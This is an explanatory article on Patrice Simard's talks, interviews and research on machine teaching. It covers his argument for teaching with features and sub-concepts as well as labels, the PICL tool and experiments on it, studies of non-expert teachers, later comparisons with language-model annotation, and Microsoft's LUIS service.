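# Patrice Simard's talks and interviews on machine teaching

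## Who Patrice Simard is and where he explained machine teaching

Patrice Simard is a computer scientist who spent more than twenty years at Microsoft and led its research on machine teaching. In machine learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence, software works out a rule from data, so no programmer has to write it. Simard describes this as extracting knowledge from data. He uses "machine teaching" for cases where there is no data to begin with and the knowledge has to come from a person, the teacher. He drew this contrast in a podcast interview, and Microsoft Research (2019) published the full transcript. In talks and interviews from 2013 to 2019, he argued that for a large class of AI models the teacher is more of a bottleneck than the learning algorithm.

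Simard uses the example of a company that wants software to pick the cooking recipes out of a large pile of web pages. The usual approach is to show a learning algorithm many pages, each with the correct *label*, "recipe" or "not a recipe." These labeled pages are the *training set*. The algorithm tells pages apart by their *features*, measurable properties such as whether a page lists ingredients. Training produces a *classifier*, a function that takes a new page and returns one of the two labels.

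Simard objects to how companies prepare training data. A company writes instructions for its labelers, sends them the pages and gets back perhaps 50,000 labels. The algorithm then has to infer from those labels what was already in the instructions, for instance that a recipe has a list of ingredients. He would "skip the middleman" and put the instructions directly into the machine.

*Machine Teaching* (2017), a position paper that Simard wrote with Amershi and nine other colleagues, defines the field by its goal. Machine teaching research tries to make the teacher "more productive at building machine learning models," while machine learning research tries to improve the learner by improving algorithms. Simard and his coauthors chose these definitions to keep the overlap between the fields small, and they concede that some work, such as research on the order in which a learner should see its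 examples, belongs to both. The paper's definition is wider than the one in the podcast. Under it, a better screen for labeling pages would count as machine teaching even if the teacher still supplied only labels.

### From neural networks to teachers

Simard comes from the tradition he criticizes. According to the biography for his 2018 talk *Machine Learning*, he finished a PhD in computer science at the University of Rochester in 1991 and then spent eight years at AT&T Bell Laboratories working on neural networks, the layered models used in deep learning. In the podcast he named Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Vladimir Vapnik and Léon Bottou as members of his group there. LeCun and Bengio had just received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, when he spoke. He said "I absolutely love that game" about the contest for better algorithms and more processors.

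He joined Microsoft Research in 1998. By his own account, he went through the company's address book, booked a meeting with everyone whose title was "architect," and asked which problems the product groups needed to solve. He started a research group on document processing in 2002. In 2006 he left Microsoft Research to become chief scientist and general manager of Live Labs Research, another research team inside the company. In 2009 he moved to adCenter, the organization that earned money from Bing search. He told the podcast that he started there as a group program manager, found within six months that he was not qualified, "sort of fired [himself]" and went back to being a chief scientist.

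Simard began the machine teaching effort after returning to Microsoft Research in 2012. Microsoft's *Machine teaching*, a feature article from April 2019, traces the idea to his observation that nearly all the papers at machine learning conferences tried to improve algorithms on carefully curated benchmarks, while in practice the teaching seemed to matter as much or more. He could have set up the team in a product group, but he said in the podcast that he chose research because he worried a product group would want results immediately. By 2019 he considered the value of the work settled, and that spring he moved the team to Microsoft Office.

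In November 2020 Simard co-founded Intelus, a Seattle startup, to pursue machine teaching outside Microsoft. GeekWire reported that he had left after Microsoft decided to commit further to deep learning instead. The article includes no comment from Microsoft on that decision, so this may well be Simard's account. When Intelus opened the public test of its first product, Duet, in late 2021, it had about 15 people, seven of them full-time employees, and Simard was funding the company himself. Duet let users build models that classify text and extract data from it, without writing code.

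### The talks and interviews

Only the podcast has a full transcript. Most of the talks have just an abstract or a title, and the videos have a few lines of description.

It begins with a session at Microsoft Research's Faculty Summit, a meeting with university researchers, which Microsoft Research's *Interaction for Machine Learning* (2013) dates to 15 July 2013. Simard shared the session with James Fogarty, Lise Getoor and Xiaojin (Jerry) Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. A video and an abstract remain. In the abstract, Fogarty, Zhu and colleagues (2013) describe the traditional human role as that of "a batch labeler," whose work ends before the learning begins, and propose letting people guide a system while it learns. Simard's later position starts from the same point, but the abstract covers all four speakers and does not use the phrase "machine teaching."

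The phrase reached the press two years later. In an article on the project, Microsoft quoted Simard as saying, "No one has really built a machine learning tool for the layman," and described his hope that a doctor or a chef would one day train models to do tasks for them. Simard appears with Christopher Bishop, also of Microsoft, in a companion video, *Machine teaching brings machine learning to the masses*. It has a one-sentence description and no transcript. Microsoft's page doesn't date the video, but it is probably from July 2015, because Engadget's *Microsoft wants you to teach computers how to learn* (2015) covered the project on 12 July of that year, and TechRadar's *Going beyond data scientists*, probably from August, mentions a video posted in July.

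"The solution is to democratize machine learning," Simard told Microsoft's writer in that first article. By the time of the podcast, he no longer liked the word. He said that everyone wants to democratize, and that he wanted machine teaching to be more ambitious. His new standard was a programmer's ability to give an assurance, before starting work, that the job is possible and to estimate how long it will take. This is the clearest change of mind in the record, and it makes his case harder to prove, because a tool can be open to everyone without offering that assurance.

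In December 2017, Simard spoke at *Teaching Machines, Robots, and Humans*, a workshop at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. He also spoke in a debate on interpretability at the conference. The conference site gives only the title of his workshop talk, *Machine Teaching* (2017). The talk has the same full title as the position paper, so the paper is probably the best guide to what he said.

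The abstract for Simard's University of Victoria talk of 19 April 2018 is the best short statement of his argument. He divides machine learning problems by where their labels come from. In vision and speech, what the system has to recognize stays stable, and people can add labels every year. Click prediction and forecasting get free labels from historical data. In such cases, algorithms and training time are the bottleneck, and he calls this "the ML researcher's paradise." He thinks labels are scarce in a much larger class of problems, such as building an app that must understand commands like "make doctor appointment after Hawaii vacation." Each such app needs its own features and examples, and a small set of labeled commands generalizes badly to new ones. He argues that these problems are not held back by a lack of faster processors or better algorithms. He also advertises "some spectacular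 results" in the abstract but gives no figures.

Two short videos from Microsoft Research followed that winter. *Machine Teaching Overview* (2018), dated 29 November, features Simard with his colleagues Alicia Edelman Pelton and Riham Mansour. *Machine Teaching Demo* (2018), dated 3 December, shows PICL, the group's tool for teaching text models. Its description doesn't include a speaker's name.

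The two fullest items came next, a feature article in April 2019 and a podcast episode on 29 May 2019. The article quotes Simard directly only once and gives much of its space to Bonsai, a company that applied machine teaching to industrial control and that Microsoft had bought the year before. The podcast episode, Microsoft Research's *Machine teaching with Dr. Patrice Simard* (2019), is the only source in which he explains his reasoning at length in his own words. Microsoft ran it again on 15 January 2020.

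INTHEBLACK, an Australian accounting magazine, quoted Simard in October 2019 as saying that a person should be able to teach a machine any task they can teach another person. Michael Davern, a professor of accounting and business information systems at the University of Melbourne, called the claim "marketing spin" and said the technology would not let machines carry out expert tasks. His objection applies much less to the version Simard had given in the podcast, which was limited to what you can teach a *nonexpert* human.

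Simard's public statements after 2020 come from his time at Intelus. He told GeekWire that machine teaching is "not extracting knowledge from data; it's extracting knowledge from the person," which is nearly the same as the 2018 definition. In IDM's *Intelus Hosts Open Beta for No-Code Automation Platform*, he complained that organizations had been "at the mercy of specialists" for a decade. An Intelus press release from February 2022 still lists him as chief executive. A search found no later statements and no keynotes beyond the talks above.

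### Two meanings of "machine teaching"

"Machine teaching" is also the name of a different field. Zhu, from the 2013 session, uses the term in *Machine Teaching* (2015) for the problem of finding the best training set when the learning algorithm and the target model are already known. This reverses ordinary machine learning by working back from a model to the data that would produce it.

His standard example is a hidden cutoff between 0 and 1. Every number below the cutoff has the label "no" and every number above it has the label "yes." The learner must locate the cutoff to within one thousandth.

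If the examples arrive at random, the learner can only narrow the cutoff to the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" so far. That gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 of them. A learner that can choose its examples needs far fewer. It queries 0.5, then the middle of whichever half must contain the cutoff, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers shrink it to 1/1,024.

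A teacher who knows that the cutoff is 0.37 needs only two examples, 0.3695 labeled "no" and 0.3705 labeled "yes." If the tolerance is tightened to one millionth, learning takes about a million random examples or twenty chosen questions, but the teacher still needs only two examples. Zhu's slides give these three numbers as 1/ε, log(1/ε) and 2, where ε is the error allowed.

The general problem is to find the smallest training set $D$ for which a known algorithm $A$ returns the target $\theta^*$:

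$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(D) = \theta^*$$

This is hard to compute in general, because every candidate training set poses its own learning problem. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Singla and Zhu (2017) use education and security to explain why it is useful even when the teacher already has the answer. A school knows what it wants a pupil to learn, and an attacker who tampers with training data knows what the victim's model should get wrong. In one experiment that Zhu reports, people who studied a computed set of examples then sorted new items with 72.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for people who studied random ones.

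Unlike Zhu's teacher, Simard's has no target model to hand over. A lawyer, for example, can tell a contract from a summons, and Simard does not want the lawyer to have to know which algorithm is running. He also measures effort by the person's time, while Zhu counts examples, and his teacher can pass on features and simpler concepts as well as labeled examples. The two-example result is therefore no evidence that a domain expert can build a classifier quickly, because it assumes that the part of the job Simard considers time-consuming is already done.

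The two fields are connected. Singla and Zhu list "fast classifier training" by a human teacher among the uses of their framework, and they name teaching through features as an open problem. The web page of Simard's team at Microsoft Research, *Machine Teaching Group* (2015), also lists Jerry Zhu among the team's alumni.

Still, the 2017 workshop where Simard spoke used Zhu's definition of machine teaching, and Singla and Zhu listed both his talk and the position paper under "Related Topics" in their opening tutorial. An earlier TechRadar article quotes Simard on tools for the layman and then, under the heading "What is machine teaching?", gives Zhu's definition almost word for word, as though it described Simard's project.

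## Teaching with features and smaller concepts as well as labels

Simard's central argument in the Microsoft Research podcast is that people don't teach each other with labeled examples alone. Suppose he wants to teach someone his own idea of a good car by walking through a parking lot and pointing out the good cars and the bad ones. The learner might conclude that a good car has an even second digit on its license plate, a rule that may fit every car he pointed at. Simard says he would instead tell a person to look at the price, the crash tests and the gas mileage, which in machine learning are features.

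The parking lot method can fail when there are too few labels. In an invented example, a learner can check 5,000 irrelevant yes-or-no facts about a car, each true of half of all cars. Each fact has about a one in 1,000 chance of matching the labels of ten cars by luck, so about five facts will match all ten. With twenty cars, each fact's chance drops to about one in a million, and the false rules are almost certainly gone. Rules that combine several facts are far more numerous and take more labels to eliminate. Labels do work if there are enough of them, and Simard accepted this for anyone who has "millions and millions of labels," but his example is about a teacher who starts with none.

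His complaint about outsourced labeling follows from the same point. Labeling instructions are mostly lists of features, so he wanted them to become the teaching language. But he said that the instructions "contain all the information to do the labeling," and his position paper gives reasons to doubt that. Simard and colleagues describe companies that discover from the finished labels that the guidelines were wrong and start again. They also argue that teachers don't know the rule they apply when labeling, because if they did, they would write it as a program and wouldn't need machine learning.

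So a teacher needs features for what they can put into words and labels for what they can't. In the podcast, Simard described the expert systems of thirty years earlier as all features and no labels, and deep learning as roughly the reverse. He placed machine teaching between the two.

### Behaviorism, books and the hypothesis space

Simard described behaviorism as the view that stimulus and response can teach anything. He called machine learning experts behaviorists if they believe a very large set of inputs and labels can do the same. His counterexample was writing a book from a scenario. He said a learner could not pick up this task even from buildings full of scenarios and their matching books. Everyone in his office building could do it, he said, because they had first learned about words, sentences, paragraphs and chapters, and about tenses, metaphors and character development, with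 each skill building on earlier ones.

The technical idea behind this is the *hypothesis space*, the set of functions that a learning algorithm searches. Each label rules out the functions that would label that example differently. A few labels may be enough if the space is small, but they leave far too many candidates if it is enormous.

Suppose a teacher wants to teach a function that turns nine yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer (this example is not Simard's). There are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of inputs. If the function is arbitrary, knowing the answers for 511 of them doesn't help predict the last, so the teacher has to label all 512. The hypothesis space contains 2⁵¹² functions, a number with 155 digits.

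Now suppose the teacher knows that the function has this form:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_9) = h\big(g_1(x_1,x_2,x_3),\; g_2(x_4,x_5,x_6),\; g_3(x_7,x_8,x_9)\big)$$

Each of the three small functions has eight possible inputs, and so does the combiner *h*. That makes 4 × 8 = 32 labels, and the space shrinks to at most 2³² functions, about four billion.

The teacher has to label the output of each small function as well as the final answer. The decomposition also has to suit the rule. If the true rule is "at least five of the nine inputs are yes," this decomposition fails however many labels the teacher adds, because each small function passes on a single yes or no and the combiner cannot distinguish two yeses in a group from three. Decomposing also saves fewer labels in practice, because real learning algorithms favor some functions over others and so seldom need every case.

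### What the system has to provide

One of the three requirements for machine teaching that Simard listed in the podcast is a learning algorithm that finds a function that fits the data whenever its hypothesis space contains one. In *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels*, Meek, Simard and Zhu (2016) call such a learner "consistent". They prove that if a consistent learner gets a training example wrong and the labels are correct, its features are not sufficient for the concept. A teacher who sees such an error therefore knows that either a label is wrong or a feature is missing, without knowing how the algorithm works.

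He called another requirement *teaching completeness*. Whenever the teacher can tell apart two examples from different classes, there must be a feature that lets the machine tell them apart too. The teacher must also be able to combine features and sub-models, over several rounds if necessary, until the desired function is in the hypothesis space. The position paper calls nearly the same principle "feature completeness" and makes the tool responsible for it. Simard and colleagues admit that feature completeness doesn't guarantee efficiency. A weak feature language may require a great many sub-models, and one so rich that features are programs would force teachers to become engineers.

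Finally, the teacher needs a practically inexhaustible pool of examples to search. Nobody has to label the pool in advance, so providing it takes less work than one might expect. In the paper's example, a teacher building a recipe classifier searches for "source of proteins" and discovers that there are recipes for insects.

The paper illustrates completeness with the exclusive or, XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features A and B is present. The learner is logistic regression, which multiplies the features by weights *a* and *b*, adds a constant *c*, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. It cannot represent XOR with A and B alone. The output must be "no" when both features are absent, so *c* < 0, and "yes" when only one is present, so *a* + *c* > 0 and *b* + *c* > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0, and since *c* is negative, *a* + *b* + *c*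 is positive as well. The model therefore outputs "yes" when both features are present, although the correct answer is "no."

If the teacher adds a third feature, "A and B," the problem disappears. One set of weights that works is A + B − 2(A and B) − 0.5:

| A | B | A and B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | no |

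Logistic regression can learn "A and B" from the two original features, for instance with the score A + B − 1.5, so the new feature can itself be a small taught model. In the paper's teaching process, the teacher starts with a small hypothesis space and enlarges it only when the wanted function turns out to be missing. Adding the feature can therefore fit the argument about shrinking the space, even though it makes the space larger.

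### The teaching loop in PICL

The position paper turns this into a loop. As long as the learner fits all its training examples, the teacher searches the pool for an example that the model gets wrong and adds it to the training set. When the learner can no longer fit them all, the teacher looks for the cause. If a label is wrong, they correct it. Otherwise, they add or edit a feature, teach a new sub-concept, or change the schema (the stated relations between concepts).

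PICL, the group's tool for text, supports this kind of teaching. According to the project's web page, Microsoft's *Platform for Interactive Concept Learning (PICL)*, a teacher begins by choosing at least one feature and searching for a few positive and negative examples. PICL retrains the model automatically after each batch of labels or change of features. It then fills in a predicted label for each new page, so the teacher only has to correct the wrong ones.

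Simard and the paper both use the example of a classifier for gardening pages. In PICL, a teacher might start by creating a dictionary, a feature that counts words from a list such as "soil," "prune" and "compost." They might then search for pages about roses, label some, add a few unrelated pages as negatives and get a first model. If PICL later marks a botanical garden's visitor page as gardening, the teacher might change the label to "not gardening" because they consider such a visit entertainment.

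The page is in the training set, but the model still misclassifies it because the page's word counts look just like those of a real gardening page. The label is correct, so a feature must be missing. The teacher starts a second, smaller classifier for botanical gardens and searches the pool for examples. They can also combine the models, for instance by searching for pages that score high on both. The small classifier's score then becomes a feature of the large one, which can learn to treat a high score as evidence that a page is not about gardening. If the teacher later decides that botanical gardens belong under gardening, they can change the relation between the two concepts without relabeling the pages.

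The paper says it is difficult to find the model's errors and to judge when the model is good enough, and calls both problems "beyond the scope of this paper." As a simple stopping rule, it suggests pausing when the teacher's time runs out.

*ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014) reports an early test of this approach. The system tested was apparently PICL's forerunner, since Microsoft's description of PICL repeats the paper's almost word for word. Team members each built a classifier for web pages about cooking, mathematics or video games, using between 406 and 767 labels. The comparison models used 330,398 labels and 10,000 standard word features. With each model set so that 80% of the pages it picked were correct, the taught models found 90% of the cooking pages, 31% of the mathematics pages and 43% of the video game pages. The comparison models found 93%, 50% and 82%.

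That result is impressive for cooking but poor for video games, where the teacher didn't know that "clan" means a group of players. Another result from the experiment goes against Simard's argument. The models got better when the team kept the teachers' labels but replaced their handmade dictionaries with the standard word features. The gain in efficiency therefore came from choosing good examples to label, not from the teachers' own features.

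### Written instructions and language models

Simard wanted people to be able to write down labeling instructions and have a model apply them directly. Language models have since made this possible.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared this with human labeling. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and gave the same written instructions to 13 language models and 165 crowd workers. The three researchers also labeled the examples themselves using those instructions. Agreement was scored from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, they averaged 0.61 with each other, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. The crowd workers, who are the middlemen in Simard's story, agreed with the researchers less than the models did. Rewriting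 one vague set of instructions raised the researchers' agreement with each other from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that. This is good evidence for skipping the middlemen, although matching researchers who often disagree among themselves is a modest standard.

Written instructions can also work about as well as examples. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had models find harmful posts on the social network Bluesky, using either a written policy or a set of earlier moderation decisions. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are harmful with the share of harmful posts that are flagged, and equals 1 when both are perfect. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples, while Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Only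 about 27 of the posts were harmful, so the first two scores are effectively tied, but the examples cost 2.7 times as much to process with that model.

The evidence is much weaker for the claim that instructions contain everything. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the predictors from 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that answers set questions about a text. Jev got the papers' own label definitions and no training. It matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had learned from the task's labels. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard tasks, so Jev might do better on a typical sample.

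They most often traced Jev's shortfall to a convention that the annotators followed but the label's name didn't reveal. In one collection of hateful posts, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" even for posts that promoted hate groups. They gave this label to 150 posts, while Jev gave it to 85. Yet writing such conventions into the questions raised scores by only 2.5 points on average, so their absence probably explains only part of the shortfall. This fits the position paper's view that people can't fully state the rules they use, but is hard to reconcile with what Simard said in the podcast.

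Other studies had similar results. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, a 2025 study of German survey answers, a model trained on labeled answers reached an F1 of 0.87, 16 points higher than prompting with a few examples. For some categories, adding a description gave worse results than a plain prompt. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) reports an average F1 for content moderation of 0.68 with no policy, 0.75 with a machine-written policy and about 0.85 with a human-written one. It also found that experts' rules mattered most where a category depends on a company's private standards, which supports Simard's belief in domain experts. The 2017 paper had warned that models built from unlabeled text would do best where text is plentiful and might miss what is specific to one field.

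Šuppa and Kopčan also tested a method close to Simard's. A language model wrote questions about the texts, Jev answered them, and a logistic regression learned from 500 labeled examples how to combine the answers. The questions work as features, though no human teacher wrote them. This method closed a median of 72% of the gap between untrained Jev and the published methods. Training a language model with 27 billion parameters directly on the same 500 labels closed 97%. Both approaches used several hundred further labels to choose the best version. So with features, a small number of labels can teach a model a lot, as Simard said. But his statement that labels "are not efficient at all" no longer holds for a model already trained on a great deal of text.

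These results also count against his view that the learning algorithm is "almost the easy part." Halterman and Keith (2024) gave detailed political science codebooks to small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, in *Codebook LLMs*. The best F1 scores on three datasets were 0.57, 0.65 and 0.21, and rose to 0.82, 0.72 and 0.38 after training on labels. Performance fell when they swapped the label names, which suggests that the models relied more on the names than on the definitions. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, two 7-billion-parameter models got worse when the instructions became clearer and longer, while most of the newer models improved. Written instructions became a practical teaching language largely because the learners got better. A current model already has a concept of a botanical garden, so one sentence could probably replace the sub-classifier that Simard's teacher had to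 build.

None of this directly refutes his argument about books, because language models don't learn to write from pairs of scenarios and books. A novel of 100,000 words is one such pair, but it gives a model about 100,000 chances to predict the next word, and developers then train the model further on instructions and human feedback. A behaviorist could reply that a passage and its next word are also an input and a label. But these labels are already in the text, and Simard had exempted tasks with plentiful labels from the start. Even an excellent novel by a language model wouldn't disprove his literal claim, but it would count against the lesson he drew from it, because next-word prediction doesn't require a teacher to break writing down into metaphors, characters and chapters and teach each one.

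## Teacher productivity and the shortage of experts

Breaking a task into features and smaller concepts takes a person's time, and Simard believed that this time was becoming the main cost of building models. His argument has four steps:

1. Organizations want far more custom models than the few people trained to build them can supply.
2. Most custom tasks start with few labels or none.
3. When labels are scarce, the teacher holds up the work more than the algorithm or the hardware does.
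4. Researchers should therefore measure how productive teachers are and try to raise it.

The claim about a shortage comes from the position paper. Simard makes the claims about labels and teachers most directly in the abstract for his 2018 Victoria talk, where he contrasts speech recognition and click prediction with commands for a single app, such as "lights on first floor off."

Part of the difference is that millions of people use the same speech recognizer, so its developers can afford to collect labels for it, while a company building its own lighting app has to pay for labels nobody else needs. The position paper also describes tasks that come up only once, such as helping a paralegal sift through hundreds of thousands of briefs. Hiring a machine learning expert for such a task would rarely be worth the money.

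### Where the teachers would come from

Simard and colleagues estimate that there are tens of thousands of machine learning experts, hundreds of thousands of data scientists and tens of millions of domain experts. They cite no source for these estimates. They also treat the last figure as a target, since they want as many machine teachers as there are software engineers, whom they put at nearly 20 million. They reject training more data scientists instead, who are scarce and expensive and whose skills they think are needed more for other work.

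In the Microsoft Research podcast, the host raised the objection that a teacher's hour usually costs more than a labeler's. To use invented rates, a company that buys 50,000 labels at ten seconds each pays about $2,100 if labelers earn $15 an hour. The same money would pay for about seven hours of teaching by a lawyer who charges $300 an hour. So teaching may save little or nothing on the labels themselves.

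The savings would have to come from the rest of the process. Simard and colleagues describe projects that pass between a problem owner, labelers, a machine learning expert and several engineers, with each round typically taking weeks. They want one person who knows the subject to be able to do all of this work. They accept that an expert who tunes the algorithm by hand will always get a better model than a teacher who leaves the tuning to the tool.

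### Measuring productivity

In the Victoria abstract, Simard defines machine teaching as "improving the human productivity given a learning algorithm." Under this definition, researchers hold the algorithm fixed and change the tool or the teaching language. The position paper proposes measuring a model's performance relative to the human effort required to build it. Neither source gives a formula or a unit for this measure. Meek and colleagues come closest, with bounds on how many features and labels an ideal teacher would need to teach a linear model. But real teachers are not ideal, and inventing a feature can take them much longer than giving a label.

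In the 2014 ICE experiment by Simard and colleagues, the cooking classifier took 6.87 hours to build, the mathematics one 5.42 and the video game one 2.64. At ten seconds per label, a person would need about 918 hours to produce the 330,398 labels behind the comparison models. The cooking teacher nearly matched the comparison model in less than 1% of that time. The video game teacher was faster but found only about half as many of the relevant pages as the comparison model did. Which teacher was more productive therefore depends on both the hours spent and how many missed pages the user can tolerate.

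The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, which is what the same people would have achieved if they had spent the same hours only labeling. They spent some of those hours on dictionaries that standard word features then outperformed, so some of that time may have been wasted.

### The parallel with programming

When the host asked about cost, Simard said that programming had already shifted its focus from performance to productivity. The first programmers, he said, were scientists who wrote assembly code, which is close to the instructions a processor runs, and who cared most about speed. As more people learned to program, programmers became the main cost, and the research literature turned to productivity. He thought machine learning was still "a literature of performance." In his analogy, the learned models are the assembly language, and teachers should be able to swap one model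 for another.

According to the position paper, FORTRAN served scientists and engineers in the 1950s, and COBOL brought in business applications in the 1960s. Personal computers in the 1980s and the web in the 1990s each greatly increased the number of programmers.

Simard and colleagues also report an informal survey. They asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write a correct version of Tetris, and whether they could do it in a month. Everyone said yes to the first question, and the answers to the second ranged from "I think so" to "why would it take more than 2 days?" They then asked a handful of machine learning experts the same two questions about teaching a machine to recognize kitchen utensils in an image as well as they could themselves. One person said yes to both. Most were less sure, and some answered "probably not."

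Simard and colleagues say the programmers are confident because they can break the problem into parts. No programmer could examine every possible Tetris screen, but they can write and test separate modules for moving the pieces, keeping score and drawing the shapes.

The difference between the two tasks would explain the answers just as well. Tetris has complete written rules, while nobody has such rules for recognizing a whisk. A programmer who had to write a utensil recognizer by hand probably wouldn't promise it in a month either. The utensil example is also odd for this paper, which lists computer vision among the fields where labels are plentiful and machine teaching is unnecessary.

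The survey explains why Simard gave up the word "democratization" and asked for the kind of assurance programmers can give. He conceded in the podcast that programmers' time estimates are usually off by a factor of three, but he thought machine learning had nothing comparable. Its theory can limit how much worse a model will do on new examples than on its training examples, provided both come from the same source, but it can't predict for a customer how good the model will be before there is any data.

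He also conceded that "not all humans are good teachers" and that teaching machines well takes some education and familiarity with the tool. This is a problem for the estimate of tens of millions. According to the position paper, a smart student can learn the elements of a programming language in a week or two but needs 6 to 12 months of practice before taking on Tetris. If teaching a machine is like programming, a lawyer would need similar practice before promising anyone a classifier by a certain date. Many more people could use a simple teaching tool than could make that promise.

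### Studies of non-experts

Researchers tested parts of this argument between 2014 and 2022. The results are now dated because none of the systems they tested let a teacher write instructions for a language model.

The ICE paper has "Enabling Non-Experts" in its title, but the teachers in its main experiment were members of Simard and colleagues' own team. Some were machine learning experts, but the best classifiers came from those who weren't. The paper's one clear non-expert is a domain expert working on Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, who took 135 minutes to build a classifier for compliments such as "Cortana, you are great." The classifier had high precision (few false alarms), but the paper doesn't report how many compliments it missed.

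Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, studied people who were already building models for their own purposes. They interviewed 14 non-experts and 10 consultants, and surveyed another 98 non-experts. Non-experts were people without a degree in machine learning, artificial intelligence, statistics or mathematics. Many non-experts judged a model only by the percentage of answers it got right, and some put faulty models into use as a result. That percentage can be badly misleading. If 2% of a company's emails contain a price quote, a model that never finds one is still 98% accurate. None of the 14 non-experts interviewed doubted that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than the consultants did.

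These interviews also complicate the first two steps of Simard's argument. Most of the non-experts started because they had a dataset, and they had no clear goal for it. Consultants said most clients came with data and might "want ML but do not yet know exactly what for." When the data wasn't sufficient, people changed the goal instead of collecting more labels. Demand therefore looks weaker than the position paper's "millions of opportunities" suggests, and the shortage of labels looks less severe. But people with a clear task and no data may never have started a project, so this study would have missed them.

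These people were also not much like Simard's lawyers and chefs. Only one of the 98 survey respondents had no programming skills. Yang and colleagues had recruited them through forums for machine learning hobbyists and the mailing lists of a large technology company and two universities.

The closest test of Simard's method came from his group. Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019), in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, recruited 24 novices and three experienced machine teachers. The novices watched about 15 minutes of training videos and had to pass a quiz. Everyone then had 45 minutes to build a classifier for travel articles by labeling examples from a pool of 90,000 news articles and blog posts and creating lists of keywords. Half the novices also received pop-up advice based on how experts work.

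| Group | Median labels or mean labels | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 91 (mean) | 0.29 |
| Novices with advice | 72 (mean) | 0.24 |
| Novices without advice | 64 (mean) | 0.22 |

Wall and colleagues emphasize that the novices came close to the experts, but nobody built a good model. A classifier with an F1 of 0.29 and equal precision and recall would be wrong about seven in ten of the articles it picked and would miss seven in ten travel articles. Wall and colleagues had not expected high quality after 45 minutes, and the short session may have hidden the advantage of experience. They also had only about ten qualified experts to choose from.

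In a result that is awkward for Simard, teachers who created more features tended to build worse models, with a correlation of −0.47. Wall and colleagues suspect the extra features made the models fit the training articles too closely. Many novices struggled to think of good features. Participants could ask the researchers whether an article counted as travel, so the study tested their skill with the tool more than their knowledge of the subject.

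In *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching*, Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022) compared the time teaching takes with the time ordinary labeling takes. Their system at Georgia Tech sorted students' questions into 26 types. For each example, the teacher gave a label, marked which words mattered and approved substitutes for them, and the system used these to generate about 16 variations. This took four to eight times as long as a plain label. The error rate was still 14.9% lower than with ordinary labeling and 4.2% lower than with active learning, in which the system picks the examples it classifies with the least confidence. These reductions are relative, so even if active learning had got 100 of the 317 test questions wrong, 4.2% would be only about four questions.

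When the methods were compared by time, ordinary labeling was ahead at first, but the teaching system did best in the end. Taneja and Sikka were the only two teachers, and they acknowledge that this may have favored their system. The study supports the idea that a teacher can usefully give more than labels, but it can't show that non-experts would do it well.

Simard's group was cautious about its progress. *Interactive machine teaching*, a paper he co-wrote with Ramos, Meek and others after the podcast, still describes building models as "beyond the reach of non-machine learning experts."

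The best evidence of wide use of machine teaching came from simple chatbots. In *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts* (2019), Pinhanez, a researcher at IBM, describes a tool in which people write sample sentences for each thing a customer might want and link them to an action. People with very limited knowledge of machine learning had built hundreds of thousands of chatbots this way. Pinhanez adds that the approach is hard to scale up, which limits the chatbots' depth and quality.

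### LUIS and the move to Office

Microsoft's tool of this kind was its Language Understanding service, LUIS, which takes a short text, identifies what the user wants and picks out the key details. Simard and colleagues say its creator, Jason Williams, based it on the principles in their position paper. According to Microsoft's 2019 feature article, companies including UPS, Progressive Insurance and Telefonica used it to develop customer service bots. Riham Mansour, who was responsible for LUIS, said a customer could provide four or five examples of a question along with the important features and keywords.

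LUIS has since closed. PeytonFraser (2025) of Microsoft wrote in *Announcing the Extension of Some Language Understanding Intelligence Service (LUIS) Functionality* that the company had planned to end it in September 2025 but extended parts of it after customer feedback. According to Microsoft's documentation, all requests to LUIS have failed since 31 March 2026.

Microsoft will also retire LUIS's successor, Conversational Language Understanding, on 31 March 2029. It recommends that customers build new projects on the models in Foundry, its general AI platform. The closures show that Microsoft no longer sees a separate teaching tool as the future of this task. They don't prove that LUIS failed, since a company may retire a product that works well.

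Simard's team moved to Office in 2019, and he said it would also keep working on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In 2020, Microsoft launched SharePoint Syntex, a paid addition to Microsoft 365 that processes documents, and advertised its use of "machine teaching." A Microsoft manager told Redmond Magazine (2020) that the company was bringing this technology to market for the first time, although Microsoft had described LUIS in similar terms a year earlier. It is unclear how much of Syntex came from Simard's team.

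### Building with language models

Before its retirement was scheduled, Conversational Language Understanding gained a feature very close to what Simard had asked for. Microsoft's release notes date it to May 2025. A customer writes a description of what each type of request means, and a language model recognizes the requests without any labels or training. The maker of a lighting app can now write a few sentences instead of providing a set of examples and keywords.

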